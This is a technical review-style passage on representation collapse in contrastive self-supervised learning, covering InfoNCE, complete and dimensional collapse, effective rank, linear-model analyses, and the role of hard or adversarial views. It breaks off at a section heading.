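# Representation collapse in contrastive learning with hard or adversarial views, and the regularisers that prevent it

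## Contrastive learning and the meanings of collapse

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network receives two altered versions of one input, such as two crops of the same photograph, along with altered versions of other inputs. Training adjusts the network to produce similar outputs for the matching pair and different outputs for the rest. A much simpler model can then use these outputs, which are lists of numbers, to name the object in a photograph or sort recordings by speaker. Collapse is the failure in which the outputs partly or wholly stop distinguishing between inputs. It can begin within the first passes over the data when one of the two versions is deliberately made difficult.

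### Views, encoder and projection head

The usual starting point is SimCLR, an image method from Google that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It has four parts. The first is a random augmentation step that crops each image, distorts its colours and blurs it, twice over, to produce two views. The second is an encoder, the standard image network ResNet-50, which turns each view into a representation of 2,048 numbers. The third is a projection head, a small network with one hidden layer, which maps that representation to an embedding of 128 numbers. The fourth is the loss, which is computed only from the embeddings. After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

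The head is discarded after training because the representation, taken from the layer before it, is more useful than the embedding it outputs. Chen and colleagues compared them with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen outputs, and the representation scored more than 10 percentage points higher. They suggest that the head learns to drop whatever differs between two views. When they rotated images during training, a small classifier could identify the rotation 67.6% of the time from the representation but only 25.6% of the time from the embedding, where guessing gives 25%. Embeddings can therefore lose information that the representation retains, so it matters which of the two vectors a claim of collapse refers to.

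Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of two different images form a negative pair. SimCLR takes its negatives from the batch. A batch of N images gives 2N views, so each view has one positive and 2(N−1) negatives, or 16,382 negatives at a batch size of 8,192.

Cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings after each is scaled to length one, measures how close they are. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The loss divides every similarity by a temperature τ, a positive number chosen in advance, so a small τ magnifies the differences between similarities. In SimCLR's ImageNet experiments, linear-probe accuracy was 59.7% at τ = 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1 and 58.0% at 1.

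### The InfoNCE loss

The loss is a version of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for predicting later parts of a signal, such as a speech recording, from earlier ones. Take one view as the anchor. Write s⁺ for its similarity to its positive and s₁, …, s_K for its similarities to K negatives. Then

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ) ) ]

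The fraction is a softmax, the probability that a classifier would give to the positive when choosing among K+1 candidates. Training minimises the average of L over all anchors.

Suppose there are three negatives and τ = 0.5. The positive has similarity 0.8 and the negatives have 0.2, 0.0 and −0.4. Dividing by τ and exponentiating gives 4.95 for the positive and 1.49, 1.00 and 0.45 for the negatives, which sum to 7.89. The positive's share is 4.95/7.89 = 0.627, so L = −ln 0.627 = 0.47. At τ = 0.1 the same similarities would give a loss of about 0.003, and the anchor would contribute almost no gradient to the encoder.

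If all four similarities are equal, the positive's share is 1/4 and L = ln 4 = 1.39, whatever their common value or the temperature. With K negatives, equal similarities give a loss of ln(K+1), which is 9.70 for 16,382 negatives. This is the chance-level loss, the loss of a classifier that guesses evenly among the candidates. An encoder that confidently picks the wrong candidate has a higher loss than one that can't tell the candidates apart. Swapping two similarities in the example, so that the positive has 0.2 and one of the negatives has 0.8, gives a loss of 1.67.

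The literature often describes this loss in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another and is zero when the two are independent. van den Oord and colleagues showed that the best possible score for a candidate is proportional to the factor by which the anchor raises that candidate's probability. Mutual information is the average logarithm of this factor. They used this to show that the mutual information between anchor and positive is at least ln(K+1) − L, with L averaged over the data. With three negatives, an average loss of 0.47 therefore implies mutual information of at least 0.92 units (in natural logarithms), while a chance-level loss gives a bound of zero. Since L cannot be negative, the bound cannot exceed ln(K+1). The same limit appears in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021), where the sample count includes the positive.

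Mutual information has not held up well as an explanation of why contrastive learning works. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, pointed to earlier results in which a tighter bound often produced worse representations. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argued that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version estimates it far better but did not improve performance on downstream tasks. During training, a loss below chance does show that the embeddings of two views share information. If the loss is at chance, the views may still share a great deal that the encoder has not found.

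### Complete and dimensional collapse

In complete collapse, the encoder gives every input the same embedding, so f(x) = c for all x. Every cosine similarity is then 1, and the InfoNCE loss is exactly ln(K+1). A loss near ln(K+1) does not necessarily mean the encoder has collapsed, because the loss is also close to this value when embeddings are widely scattered but an anchor's positive is no nearer to it than the negatives are.

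Dimensional collapse needs a little linear algebra. Collect N embeddings z₁, …, z_N, each with d numbers, let z̄ be their mean, and form the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

The d eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix are the variances of the embeddings along d perpendicular directions. Under complete collapse, all of them are zero. Under dimensional collapse, only some are at or near zero, so the embeddings still differ from each other, but almost entirely along the remaining directions. Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, define dimensional collapse as every eigenvalue after the first r being at most some small ε, with r smaller than both N and d. They don't require exact zeros because in practice the variance along a direction never quite vanishes. The number of "collapsed dimensions"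 therefore depends on the chosen cut-off.

Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced the term dimensional collapse in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, where they deliberately produced both kinds of collapse. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images with a loss that only pulled the two views of an image together, with no negatives. They then changed only the treatment of the 128 outputs.

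| Treatment of the outputs | Linear-probe accuracy | Average standard deviation | Average correlation between outputs | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.44% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Each output rescaled to unit variance | 70.85% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 |
| Outputs rescaled and decorrelated | 84.41% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 |

With no treatment, the representation collapses completely. Rescaling forces every output to vary, but they all vary together, so the 128 outputs carry little more information than a single number. Decorrelation prevents this too. The worst representation has the lowest loss, but this loss uses no negatives, so a constant output minimises it.

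The rescaled run also shows that checking outputs one at a time is not enough, because a per-output standard deviation detects an output that has become constant but misses two outputs that vary together. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) made this distinction for SimSiam, another method without negatives. When they trained a small SimSiam network on 5% or more of ImageNet, roughly the last 80 of its 512 singular values fell to zero. They concluded that collapse is a matter of degree.

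### Effective rank

If collapse comes in degrees, it helps to have a number for the degree. Effective rank is the usual one. Take the spectrum of the embeddings, divide each value by the total so that the shares p₁, …, p_d add up to 1, and compute

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

The sum is the entropy of the shares. Its exponential is d if all d shares are equal, and 1 if one share is 1 and the others are 0. Suppose four dimensions have shares 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The large share adds 0.97 × 0.0305 = 0.030 to the entropy, and the three small ones add 3 × 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.138. The total is 0.168, so the measure is exp(0.168) = 1.18, even though all four dimensions have nonzero shares.

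Papers compute effective rank from different spectra. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) uses the singular values of the embedding matrix, while *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) uses the eigenvalues of the covariance. For centred embeddings, the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, and squaring exaggerates the gaps. If the four shares above came from eigenvalues, the singular values of the same embeddings would give an effective rank of about 2.2. Effective ranks from two papers may therefore not be comparable even when the embeddings are.

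Effective rank is undefined under complete collapse, because every eigenvalue is zero and each one's share of the total is 0/0. The reported value then depends on how the implementation handles the division. For instance, adding the same tiny constant to each eigenvalue makes all the shares equal and gives a constant encoder the maximum score of d. It is therefore worth also checking the total variance or the average cosine similarity. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* pairs effective rank with the average similarity between random pairs, which goes to 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

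Garrido and colleagues found, across 110 models, that a high effective rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise comparing effective rank only between runs of the same method. Across 22 SimSiam models, Li and colleagues found that their own measure of collapse explained 21% of the variation in linear-probe accuracy, and the training objective on held-out images explained 6%. Together, the two explained 95%.

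### Failures that resemble collapse

Class collapse occurs in supervised contrastive learning, where all examples with the same label count as positives for each other. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi et al., 2023) illustrates its definition with cats and dogs labelled only by species, some of each fluffy and some not. Class collapse has happened when no linear classifier on the embeddings can predict fluffiness better than chance. The embeddings of cats and dogs may still be far apart, so class collapse does not imply complete collapse. In the paper's small linear experiment, the encoder had separated all four groups by epoch 45 and later merged the groups within each class.

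In feature suppression, which can occur without labels, the encoder learns one easy feature that is enough to match the views and leaves out the others. Colour is the classic example because two crops of a photograph tend to have similar colour histograms, which is why SimCLR distorts colours as well as cropping. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, 2020) found that a few bits of easy shared information can weaken or prevent the learning of other features.

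In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) formally define an encoder as suppressing a feature if the distribution of its embeddings is the same whatever value the feature takes. They prove that, with unlimited negatives and features spread evenly over a sphere, both an encoder that suppresses a given feature and one that separates all its values can minimise InfoNCE. The suppressing encoder in the proof spreads its embeddings over the entire sphere, so it has the highest possible effective rank as well as the lowest possible loss, and neither measure would reveal the suppression.

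The effect also appeared in practice. Among 33 encoders trained on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, those with a lower InfoNCE loss made fewer errors on colour and more on shape and texture. Making the task harder, through a lower temperature or harder negatives, reduced errors on shape and texture but increased errors on colour. Harder training examples can therefore change what an encoder learns without causing collapse, so a drop in linear-probe accuracy after introducing them is, by itself, weak evidence of collapse.

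In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) use the broader term "semantic impoverishment" for low probe accuracy despite a fairly high effective rank. They distinguish it from dimensional collapse because either can occur without the other.

Some runs look collapsed but are only slow. *Neurograf v1* (2026), the report on a family of Romanian language models, describes two embedding models over 100,000 steps of contrastive training. At first, the similarities of positive and negative pairs were poorly separated and could even move in the same direction. They began to diverge clearly only after several thousand steps. Someone who looked only at the gap between the two similarities before then could easily have called it collapse. In a slow run, different inputs still get different embeddings and the spectrum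 is still broad, but the encoder hasn't yet learned which embeddings belong together.

### Why negatives looked like protection

If a loss only pulls positive pairs together, a constant encoder minimises it. Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove this for the squared distance between two views, where the constant encoder reaches the minimum loss of zero. With K negatives, a constant encoder has a loss of ln(K+1), and any encoder that picks out positives even slightly better than chance has a lower one. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, the 2020 paper that introduced SimSiam, states that negative pairs "preclude constant outputs from the solution space".

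Wang and Isola gave the intuition a theorem. As the number of negatives K grows, the loss minus ln K approaches the sum of two terms:

−(1/τ) E[ f(x)·f(y) ] + E ln E exp( f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ )

Here x and y are a positive pair, x⁻ is an independent input and f gives embeddings of length one. The first term is lowest when the two views of every input get identical embeddings, a property called alignment. The second is lowest when embeddings cover the sphere evenly, which is called uniformity. A constant encoder has perfect alignment but no uniformity. Its two terms are −1/τ and +1/τ, which cancel and leave the loss at chance level. Covering the sphere evenly uses every dimension equally, so by this argument negatives should also prevent dimensional collapse.

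However, the theorem describes the best possible encoder, which training may not find. Jing, Vincent and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). They trained SimCLR with a two-layer projection head on ImageNet for 100 epochs by the standard recipe, then plotted the singular values of the covariance matrix of the 128-dimensional validation embeddings on a logarithmic scale. Some had dropped to zero. Jing and Tian later put the count at about 30, nearly a quarter of the dimensions, in Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022).

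This collapse was mild, and SimCLR with the two-layer head still reached a linear-probe accuracy of 66.5% in the same paper. Without any head, the collapse appeared in the 2,048-dimensional representation, and accuracy was 51.5%. In simplified linear networks, Jing and colleagues traced the lost dimensions to strong augmentation and to gradient descent's tendency towards low-rank solutions. The problem has persisted despite several attempts to remove it, and in 2026 Manna and colleagues still called it "an ever-present issue".

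All of this happened with ordinary random views. An adversary that chooses one view to maximise the loss is a much harsher test, and training with ARIEL, a 2022 graph-learning method that uses such views, could fail in the first epochs. A loss with negatives is high for a collapsed encoder. Why, then, can a hard view still cause collapse, and which additions to the loss reliably prevent it?

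## When training can leave the collapsed state

With negatives in the loss, a collapsed encoder has a higher loss than one that matches views even slightly better than chance. But gradient descent follows only the local slope of the loss at the current weights, so how well negatives protect against collapse depends on the shape of the loss near the collapsed state and on how close to that state training starts. *Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that contrastive training starts from random weights, and that the architecture and training dynamics determine which solution it reaches.

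### The collapsed state is a flat spot in the loss

If every embedding is the same unit vector, every cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. Turning one embedding by a small angle θ lowers its similarity to the others by only about θ²/2. This change has no first-order term, so the gradient on every embedding is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient on every encoder weight is also zero, whatever the architecture. The collapsed state is therefore a stationary point, and gradient descent that starts exactly there stays there.

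Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, prove this for InfoNCE and add a second case, in which all embeddings lie on one line, some pointing one way and some the other. Each embedding's gradient then points along the embedding itself, so rescaling to length one cancels it. They call these solutions local optima, but their proof shows only that the gradient vanishes, which is also true at local maxima and saddle points. The next terms in the expansion of the loss determine which kind of point each solution is.

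### The loss when similarities are nearly equal

When all K+1 similarities are equal, the softmax gives each candidate a probability of 1/(K+1). Raising the positive's similarity by a small amount δ lowers the loss by [K/(K+1)] × δ/τ. Raising one negative's similarity by δ increases the loss by [1/(K+1)] × δ/τ. Adding up these effects gives

L ≈ ln(K+1) − [K/((K+1)τ)] × (s⁺ − s̄)

where s⁺ is the positive similarity and s̄ is the mean of the K negative similarities.

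With three negatives at similarities 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89, a positive at 0.92, and τ = 0.5, the gap s⁺ − s̄ is 0.02 and the formula gives 1.3863 − 1.5 × 0.02 = 1.3563. The exact loss is 1.3565. The approximation holds when the differences between similarities are small compared with τ. The next term in the expansion is V/(2τ²), where V is the variance of the K+1 similarities. This term is never negative, and it eventually stops the embeddings from spreading further.

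Near collapse, the loss depends only on the average gap between positive and negative similarities, so all negatives count equally. InfoNCE gives extra weight to hard negatives only once the similarities have begun to differ.

### Which directions lead out

The simplest encoder that can collapse is a single matrix W, which maps a view x to the embedding z = Wx. It has collapsed when W = 0. Let x be the anchor and x′ the other view of the same input, with embedding z′ = Wx′. Each negative is the x′ of an independent input. Let τ = 1 and let the similarity be −|z − z′|²/2, which differs from cosine similarity only by a constant when embeddings have length one.

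Expanding the squares gives the average similarities:

- positive pairs: −½E|Wx|² − ½E|Wx′|² + E[(Wx)·(Wx′)]
- negative pairs: −½E|Wx|² − ½E|Wx′|² + E[Wx]·E[Wx′]

The terms for length are the same in both lines and cancel in the difference. What remains is the covariance of the two embeddings, and the loss near collapse is

L ≈ ln(K+1) − [K/(K+1)] Tr( W Cov(x, x′) Wᵀ )

The gain from leaving collapse is [K/(K+1)] Tr(W Cov(x, x′) Wᵀ), where the trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it adds up how much each embedding coordinate's values for the two views vary together across inputs. Training leaves collapse along directions in which the two views vary together. This criterion follows from the definition of the loss in a deliberately simple setting, and its usefulness depends on how well it matches published theory and real networks.

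If the views have positive covariance along some direction, W = 0 is not a minimum, because a small weight in that direction lowers the loss. If the covariance is negative along every direction, W = 0 is a local minimum and training pulls small weights back to zero. For example, if one view were always the negative of the other, x′ = −x, a linear encoder would collapse even though the views share all their information.

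In that example, a more flexible encoder might leave the collapsed state by computing |x|, which is the same for both views. The criterion also applies to such encoders. With cosine similarity and negatives from the other view, the average gap between positive and negative similarities is exactly Tr Cov(z, z′), whatever network produces the embeddings. A nearly constant network can leave collapse if some small change to its weights makes its outputs for the two views vary together. Information shared by the views does not help at this stage if the network cannot quickly learn to compute it.

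### Does strong noise cause collapse?

Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What Shapes the Loss Landscape of Self Supervised Learning?*, analysed the same linear encoder with random noise as the alteration. Each view is an input plus its own independent noise, and the negatives carry independent noise too. Two views of an input share only the input, so Cov(x, x′) = A, where A is the covariance of the inputs, and the criterion predicts that the loss falls by [K/(K+1)] Tr(W A Wᵀ). Ziyin and colleagues averaged over a whole training set instead of using K negatives and obtained Tr(W A Wᵀ). The two results agree for large K, since K/(K+1) approaches 1 as K grows.

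In their calculation, pulling the positive pair together adds Tr(W Q Wᵀ) to the loss, because the noise keeps the two views apart. Pushing negatives apart subtracts Tr(W A Wᵀ) + Tr(W Q Wᵀ), because noise also separates different inputs. The two noise terms cancel, leaving only the data term. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that plain InfoNCE does not collapse in this model, however strong the noise.

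Jing and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from what looks like the same model. They showed that the weight matrix W of a linear encoder changes at a rate W·X, where X is a weighted covariance of the data minus a weighted covariance of the augmentation. If the augmentation is strong enough to give X a negative eigenvalue, and X stays fixed, the weights along that direction decay exponentially to zero. In a simulation with a 16 × 16 weight matrix, they added noise to eight of the 16 input dimensions, and singular values of the weights vanished as the noise grew. Ziyin and colleagues knew of this result, but wrote that competition between data and augmentation is not sufficient for collapse, and that collapse would not occur in Jing's setting.

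The loss functions differ in one detail, as Jing and colleagues take the negatives from the anchor's own branch and the partner from the other. Their simulation sets the covariances of the anchors x and the differences x′ − x separately, which fits a clean anchor and a noisy partner. The negatives would then be clean too.

The derivation above can test whether this matters. For an anchor x, a partner p and an independent negative n, all with the same mean, the gain from leaving collapse becomes [K/(K+1)] Tr(W M Wᵀ) with

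M = Cov(x, p) + ½[Var(n) − Var(p)]

where Var is the covariance matrix of a single view. Let a be the variance of the data along some direction and q that of the noise.

| Views that carry noise | Source of negatives | M | Collapse along a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, independently | Either view | A | Never |
| Partner only | Partner's view, so noisy | A | Never |
| Partner only | Anchor's view, so clean | A − Q/2 | When q > 2a |

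The disagreement comes from the noise on the negatives. If the negatives are as noisy as the positive partner, the noise cancels. If they are less noisy, the noise adds more distance to the positive pair than to the negative pairs, and strong enough noise outweighs the spread of the data. The threshold is 2a, rather than the a that Jing's summary might suggest, because Jing and colleagues measure that spread by the differences between pairs of inputs, which have twice the variance of a single input.

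Assuming a fixed X also matters because it removes a correction that occurs when X changes with the weights. If both views carry independent noise, X can't have a negative eigenvalue near collapse, because the noise in the anchors raises the data term by as much as it raises the augmentation term. Further from collapse, the softmax gives more weight to pairs of inputs that are already close, which shrinks the data term and can make an eigenvalue negative. As the weights then decay, the softmax evens out and the eigenvalue becomes positive again.

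SimCLR alters each view using the same random procedure and takes negatives from both, so it belongs in the table's first row. A method that alters one view much more than the other, and compares the milder view with other mild views, is closer to the last row.

Ziyin and colleagues report one exception for independent noise. If the positive's term in the denominator of the loss has a weight α below 1, the noise enters their expansion with a coefficient of (1 − α)/N, where N is the number of training examples, so its effect is tiny for a large dataset. The derivation above doesn't reproduce this effect, because changing the positive's weight turns the factor K/(K+1) into K/(K+α) and leaves the covariance unchanged.

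Changing the balance between attraction and repulsion has a much larger effect. Ziyin and colleagues also studied a version of InfoNCE that multiplies the repulsive part by a factor β. With β = 0.5, the repulsive part offsets only half of the penalty on noise, and a direction collapses once the noise is as strong as the data. With β above 1, no direction collapses.

In Ziyin and colleagues' theorem, "no collapse" means that no direction vanishes entirely. For Gaussian data and noise, with variances a and q along a direction, the squared weight along that direction settles at a/(2(a+q)²). With a = 1, this is 0.5 without noise and 0.0007 at q = 25. The variance of the embeddings along that direction, including noise, falls from 0.5 to 0.019, so a researcher who counts dimensions with a cut-off could still call the direction collapsed. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a linear model for 5,000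 steps on 32-dimensional Gaussian data, the smallest singular values shrank as the noise increased but did not reach zero, as predicted.

### Normalisation, bias and weight decay

SimCLR rescales its embeddings to length one, but neither linear model above does. Ziyin and colleagues modelled this step as a penalty that holds the average squared length at a fixed value, and found that it alone can cause dimensional collapse.

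Rearranging their theorem gives a simple form. Let r = a/(a+q) be the share of a direction's variance that comes from the data, let d be the number of surviving directions, and let r̄ be the average share among them. With an average squared length of one and τ = 1, the variance of the embeddings along a direction is

1/d + (r − r̄)/2

A direction collapses when its share is more than 2/d below the average, because its variance would otherwise be negative. Suppose 100 directions survive with an average share of 0.90. A direction with a share just below 0.88 then gets no variance, even though the noise along it is only about 14% as strong as the data. It would have survived without normalisation. Because the total variance is fixed, more variance in one direction leaves less for the others, so a direction's survival depends on how little noise it has relative to the data, compared with the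 other directions.

In their simulation with normalised outputs, the smallest variance of the data was about 0.2, and collapse began at noise far below that. Normalisation may therefore explain the roughly 30 lost dimensions that Jing and colleagues found in SimCLR embeddings. It matches SimCLR better than clean negatives do, since SimCLR has noisy negatives and normalised embeddings. A temperature below 1 acts like a greater length in this formula and widens the margin, but it also takes the embeddings out of the range where the expansion is accurate. 2/d shouldn't be read as a threshold for real networks.

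When representations are normalised, adding a bias term (a constant vector b) to Wx lets the encoder satisfy the length constraint with b alone and leave W at zero. Ziyin and colleagues show that this makes complete collapse possible again under some conditions.

Weight decay of strength γ adds γ Tr(W Wᵀ), which is γ times the sum of squared weights, to the loss. This cancels part of the gain from leaving collapse. In the model of Ziyin and colleagues, a direction leaves only if its data variance exceeds γ. The covariance criterion replaces the data variance with K/((K+1)τ) times the cross-view covariance. Typical values of γ are small. Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, used 10⁻⁶ for SimCLR on CIFAR-100. Weight decay of that size can determine whether a direction leaves collapse only if the features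 that reach the last layer barely vary together across views, as in a nearly constant network.

Ziyin and colleagues compared the theory with real networks by training a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with the SimCLR loss, normalised outputs and a weight decay of 10⁻³. After training, they multiplied the last layer's weights by different factors and plotted the loss. With stronger augmentation, the stability of the zero-weight point changed, much as in the linear model. This supports the theory qualitatively, but only for the last layer of trained networks.

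### Networks with more than one layer

Jing and colleagues described a second cause of dimensional collapse, which needs no strong augmentation. They took an encoder made of two matrices, z = W₂W₁x, with X positive definite, so that a single matrix would keep every direction. The proof has two steps. Gradient descent first aligns the layers, so that each output direction of W₁ feeds exactly one input direction of W₂. Each pair of matched singular values σ₁ and σ₂ then grows at the rates

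dσ₁/dt = σ₁σ₂²g and dσ₂/dt = σ₂σ₁²g

where g is the strength of X along that direction. A small pair grows very slowly, because each layer's growth depends on the other layer.

If σ₁ = σ₂ = σ and g stays constant, σ takes (1/σ₀² − 1)/(2g) to grow from σ₀ to 1, which is about 50/g from 0.1 and about 5,000/g from 0.01. With a single layer, where dσ/dt = gσ, the times are 2.3/g and 4.6/g. Adding the second layer raises the ratio between the two times from 2 to about 100. The directions that grow first also lower the loss, which shrinks X for the other directions because the softmax weights on the negatives fall as the positive's probability rises. The slower directions may therefore never catch up.

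Jing and colleagues say that the covariance of the embeddings becomes low-rank. Their equations support a slightly weaker claim, because when X is positive definite, no singular value that starts above zero shrinks. Ziyin and colleagues proved that, for a single matrix, every local minimum has the highest possible rank. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how fast training proceeds and the second concerns where it can end.

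Jing and colleagues' experiments on projection heads give some evidence that real layers align in this way. If they do, only the singular values of a linear head should matter, not its rotation. On ImageNet, SimCLR reached a linear-probe accuracy of 61.1% with a trainable linear head and 60.2% with a head restricted to a diagonal matrix. With an orthogonal head, whose singular values are all equal, it reached 52.2%, little better than with no head. A fixed low-rank diagonal head did best of these, at 62.7%. Jing and colleagues say that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear head does better still.

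*On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins and colleagues, 2023) solves a linearised model of Barlow Twins, a method that decorrelates the outputs and uses no negatives, for training from very small initial weights. The model learns its embedding dimensions one at a time, in separate steps. Deep ResNets showed the same pattern when trained with Barlow Twins, SimCLR or VICReg, which also uses no negatives. A low effective rank early in training is therefore partly normal, and a single early measurement isn't enough to distinguish a slow encoder from one that has permanently lost dimensions.

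Dimensions also tend to be lost in layers close to the loss. Manna and colleagues trained SimCLR without a projection head on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The singular values of the encoder's last layer fell sharply, but those of the layer before it hardly changed. They also proved that if a linear layer's input varies in every direction, an output direction can lose all its variance only if the layer's weights for that direction are zero. This is the same collapse of W as in the linear theories, but confined to the layer that the loss acts on.

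Losing dimensions in the projection head can even help the encoder. Cosentino and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a linear head from 512 to 128 dimensions on CIFAR-100, using three strengths of augmentation. Stronger augmentation lowered the head's rank and made the encoder's representation more useful, and the representation kept nearly all of its 512 dimensions in all three cases. According to their analysis, the head becomes insensitive to augmentation by removing the directions that augmentation changes, so the encoder doesn't have to remove them.

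Ziyin and colleagues built a two-feature example of the same effect, with β = 0.5 to make collapse easy. The label depended only on the first feature. Adding noise to the second feature made that feature collapse and improved prediction, while adding equal noise to both made prediction worse once collapse set in. Whether dimensional collapse does harm depends on which directions are lost, while complete collapse loses all of them.

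### Why the first epochs are the exposed period

Randomly initialised networks often begin near collapse. *Mind the Gap* (2022), a study of models that embed images and text together, proves that a wide random linear layer followed by a ReLU activation very probably increases the cosine similarity between two inputs. Stacking such layers brings the average similarity close to 1. *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (2021) reports that deep fully connected networks, in the limit, send all inputs of the same length to a single point.

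Both results concern plain fully connected layers, and modern image networks have shortcuts and normalisation layers that weaken the effect. The untrained ResNet-18 of Cosentino and colleagues already used almost all of its 512 dimensions. However, outputs can have high rank and still be very similar. If every output consists of a common vector of length 10 plus an individual part of length 1, perpendicular to the common vector and to the other individual parts, any two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The outputs use many dimensions, but their similarities are nearly equal, so the InfoNCE loss at a moderate temperature is close to chance.

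From such a start, the gradient away from collapse is weak. In the linear model, the drop in the loss is quadratic in W and the gradient is proportional to W, so a spread ten times smaller makes the gradient ten times smaller and the drop a hundred times smaller. The spread grows exponentially at a rate set by the cross-view covariance, so training at first looks stuck at ln(K+1). Halving the covariance doubles the length of this plateau, so an adversary that lowers the covariance between the views lengthens it. At zero covariance the plateau never ends. Ziyin and colleagues likewise note that learning along a direction effectively freezes when its term in the expansion vanishes. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size, can shorten the plateau but cannot make a negative covariance positive.

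Giakoumoglou and colleagues call the resistance of contrastive losses to collapse self-limiting. As the embeddings become more alike, all cosine similarities approach 1 and each negative's contribution to the gradient shrinks to the order of 1/K, so the total repulsion stays bounded instead of growing. They contrast this with explicit regularisers, for which they prove that the penalty is above zero at collapse. But that result concerns only the value of the loss at collapse, which is also high for InfoNCE. Showing that training can escape requires looking at the slope of the loss near collapse.

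They also argue that the protection weakens in proportion to the number of negatives. They tested this by training a small vision transformer on STL-10 images with a contrastive loss and a loss for predicting hidden image patches.

| Batch size | Linear probe without a regulariser | Linear probe with a regulariser | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 44.2% | 52.8% | 8.6 |
| 256 | 48.1% | 53.7% | 5.6 |
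| 512 | 51.6% | 55.0% | 3.4 |

The regulariser clearly helps more with small batches. Judging by the covariance criterion, weaker repulsion near collapse is probably not the reason. The factor K/(K+1) is 0.992 for a batch of 128 and 0.998 for a batch of 512, so the average force near collapse is practically the same. Smaller batches give noisier gradients and an easier matching task, and either could lower accuracy. The runs without a regulariser were also far from collapsed, with an effective rank of about 168 out of 256 at the largest batch size. The self-limiting argument holds close to collapse, but these runs are weak evidence for it.

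A large learning rate can also collapse embeddings that start out well spread. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón simulated 50 random embeddings in 50 dimensions, with both views of each input already at the same point, and applied gradient descent on InfoNCE at τ = 0.1. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 the embeddings spread out, but at a rate of 1 they moved in a common direction and ended on a single line, the other stationary solution in their proof. The repulsion overshot and caused this collapse; attraction between positives had no effect because they coincided from the start.

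They saw the same failure in full training runs on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a batch size of 1,024, where the contrastive baselines collapsed at a learning rate of 10. Rates that high are unusual, and the runs used labels for part of the training, so the results show that the failure can occur but provide little evidence about ordinary settings.

The paper also derives a safe range of learning rates around τ/2, but the derivation is flawed. According to its bound, one step of size η multiplies the length of the mean embedding by at most |1 − 2η/τ| × (2/σ²) × K/(K+1), where σ is the smallest length of an embedding before normalisation. At η = 0 the mean doesn't change, yet for σ² above 2 the bound would require it to shrink. The error is in the step of the proof that factors the update into a product. The simulation doesn't depend on the bound and remains the better guide.

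Normalising the embeddings may explain why such a collapse lasts. The gradient on an embedding before normalisation is always perpendicular to it, so every step makes it longer. At τ = 0.1, a single step with a learning rate of 1 can stretch an embedding from length 1 to about 20. The gradient is inversely proportional to the length, and a step of a given size turns a longer vector by a smaller angle, so later steps would turn the embedding about 400 times more slowly, all else being equal. Even if a direction of escape exists, following it could take longer than the training run.

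## How a hard view pulls the encoder towards collapse

Training can leave the collapsed state only along directions in which the two views of an input have positive covariance. A view that depends on what the encoder currently computes can make this covariance zero or negative, and training then shrinks small weights back to zero. Hard negatives, the setting where engineers first reported early collapse, cause it through a different mechanism.

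### What makes an example hard

Strong random augmentation uses smaller crops, heavier colour distortion or more noise. It does not depend on the encoder, so the distribution of views for each image stays the same throughout training.

A hard view is one that the current encoder matches poorly to its partner. Random augmentation produces some by chance, and a training procedure can also select them. Ferreira, Rapant and Hutter (2023), in *Hard View Selection for Contrastive Learning*, draw four random views of each image, compute the loss for all six pairs and train only on the pair with the highest loss. After 100 epochs on ImageNet, this raised linear-probe accuracy from 63.40% to 65.33% for SimCLR and from 68.20% to 68.98% for SimSiam. In more than 40% of cases, the selected pair was also the one whose crops overlapped least, compared with 17% for a random choice.

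To create an adversarial view, a method searches for the change to an input that maximises the contrastive loss, within a limit on the size of the change. ARIEL does this for graphs. The search can produce views that random augmentation almost never would.

A hard negative is a different input whose embedding lies close to the anchor's, so it competes more strongly with the positive. It does not change either view of the anchor's input.

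### A view that flips a feature

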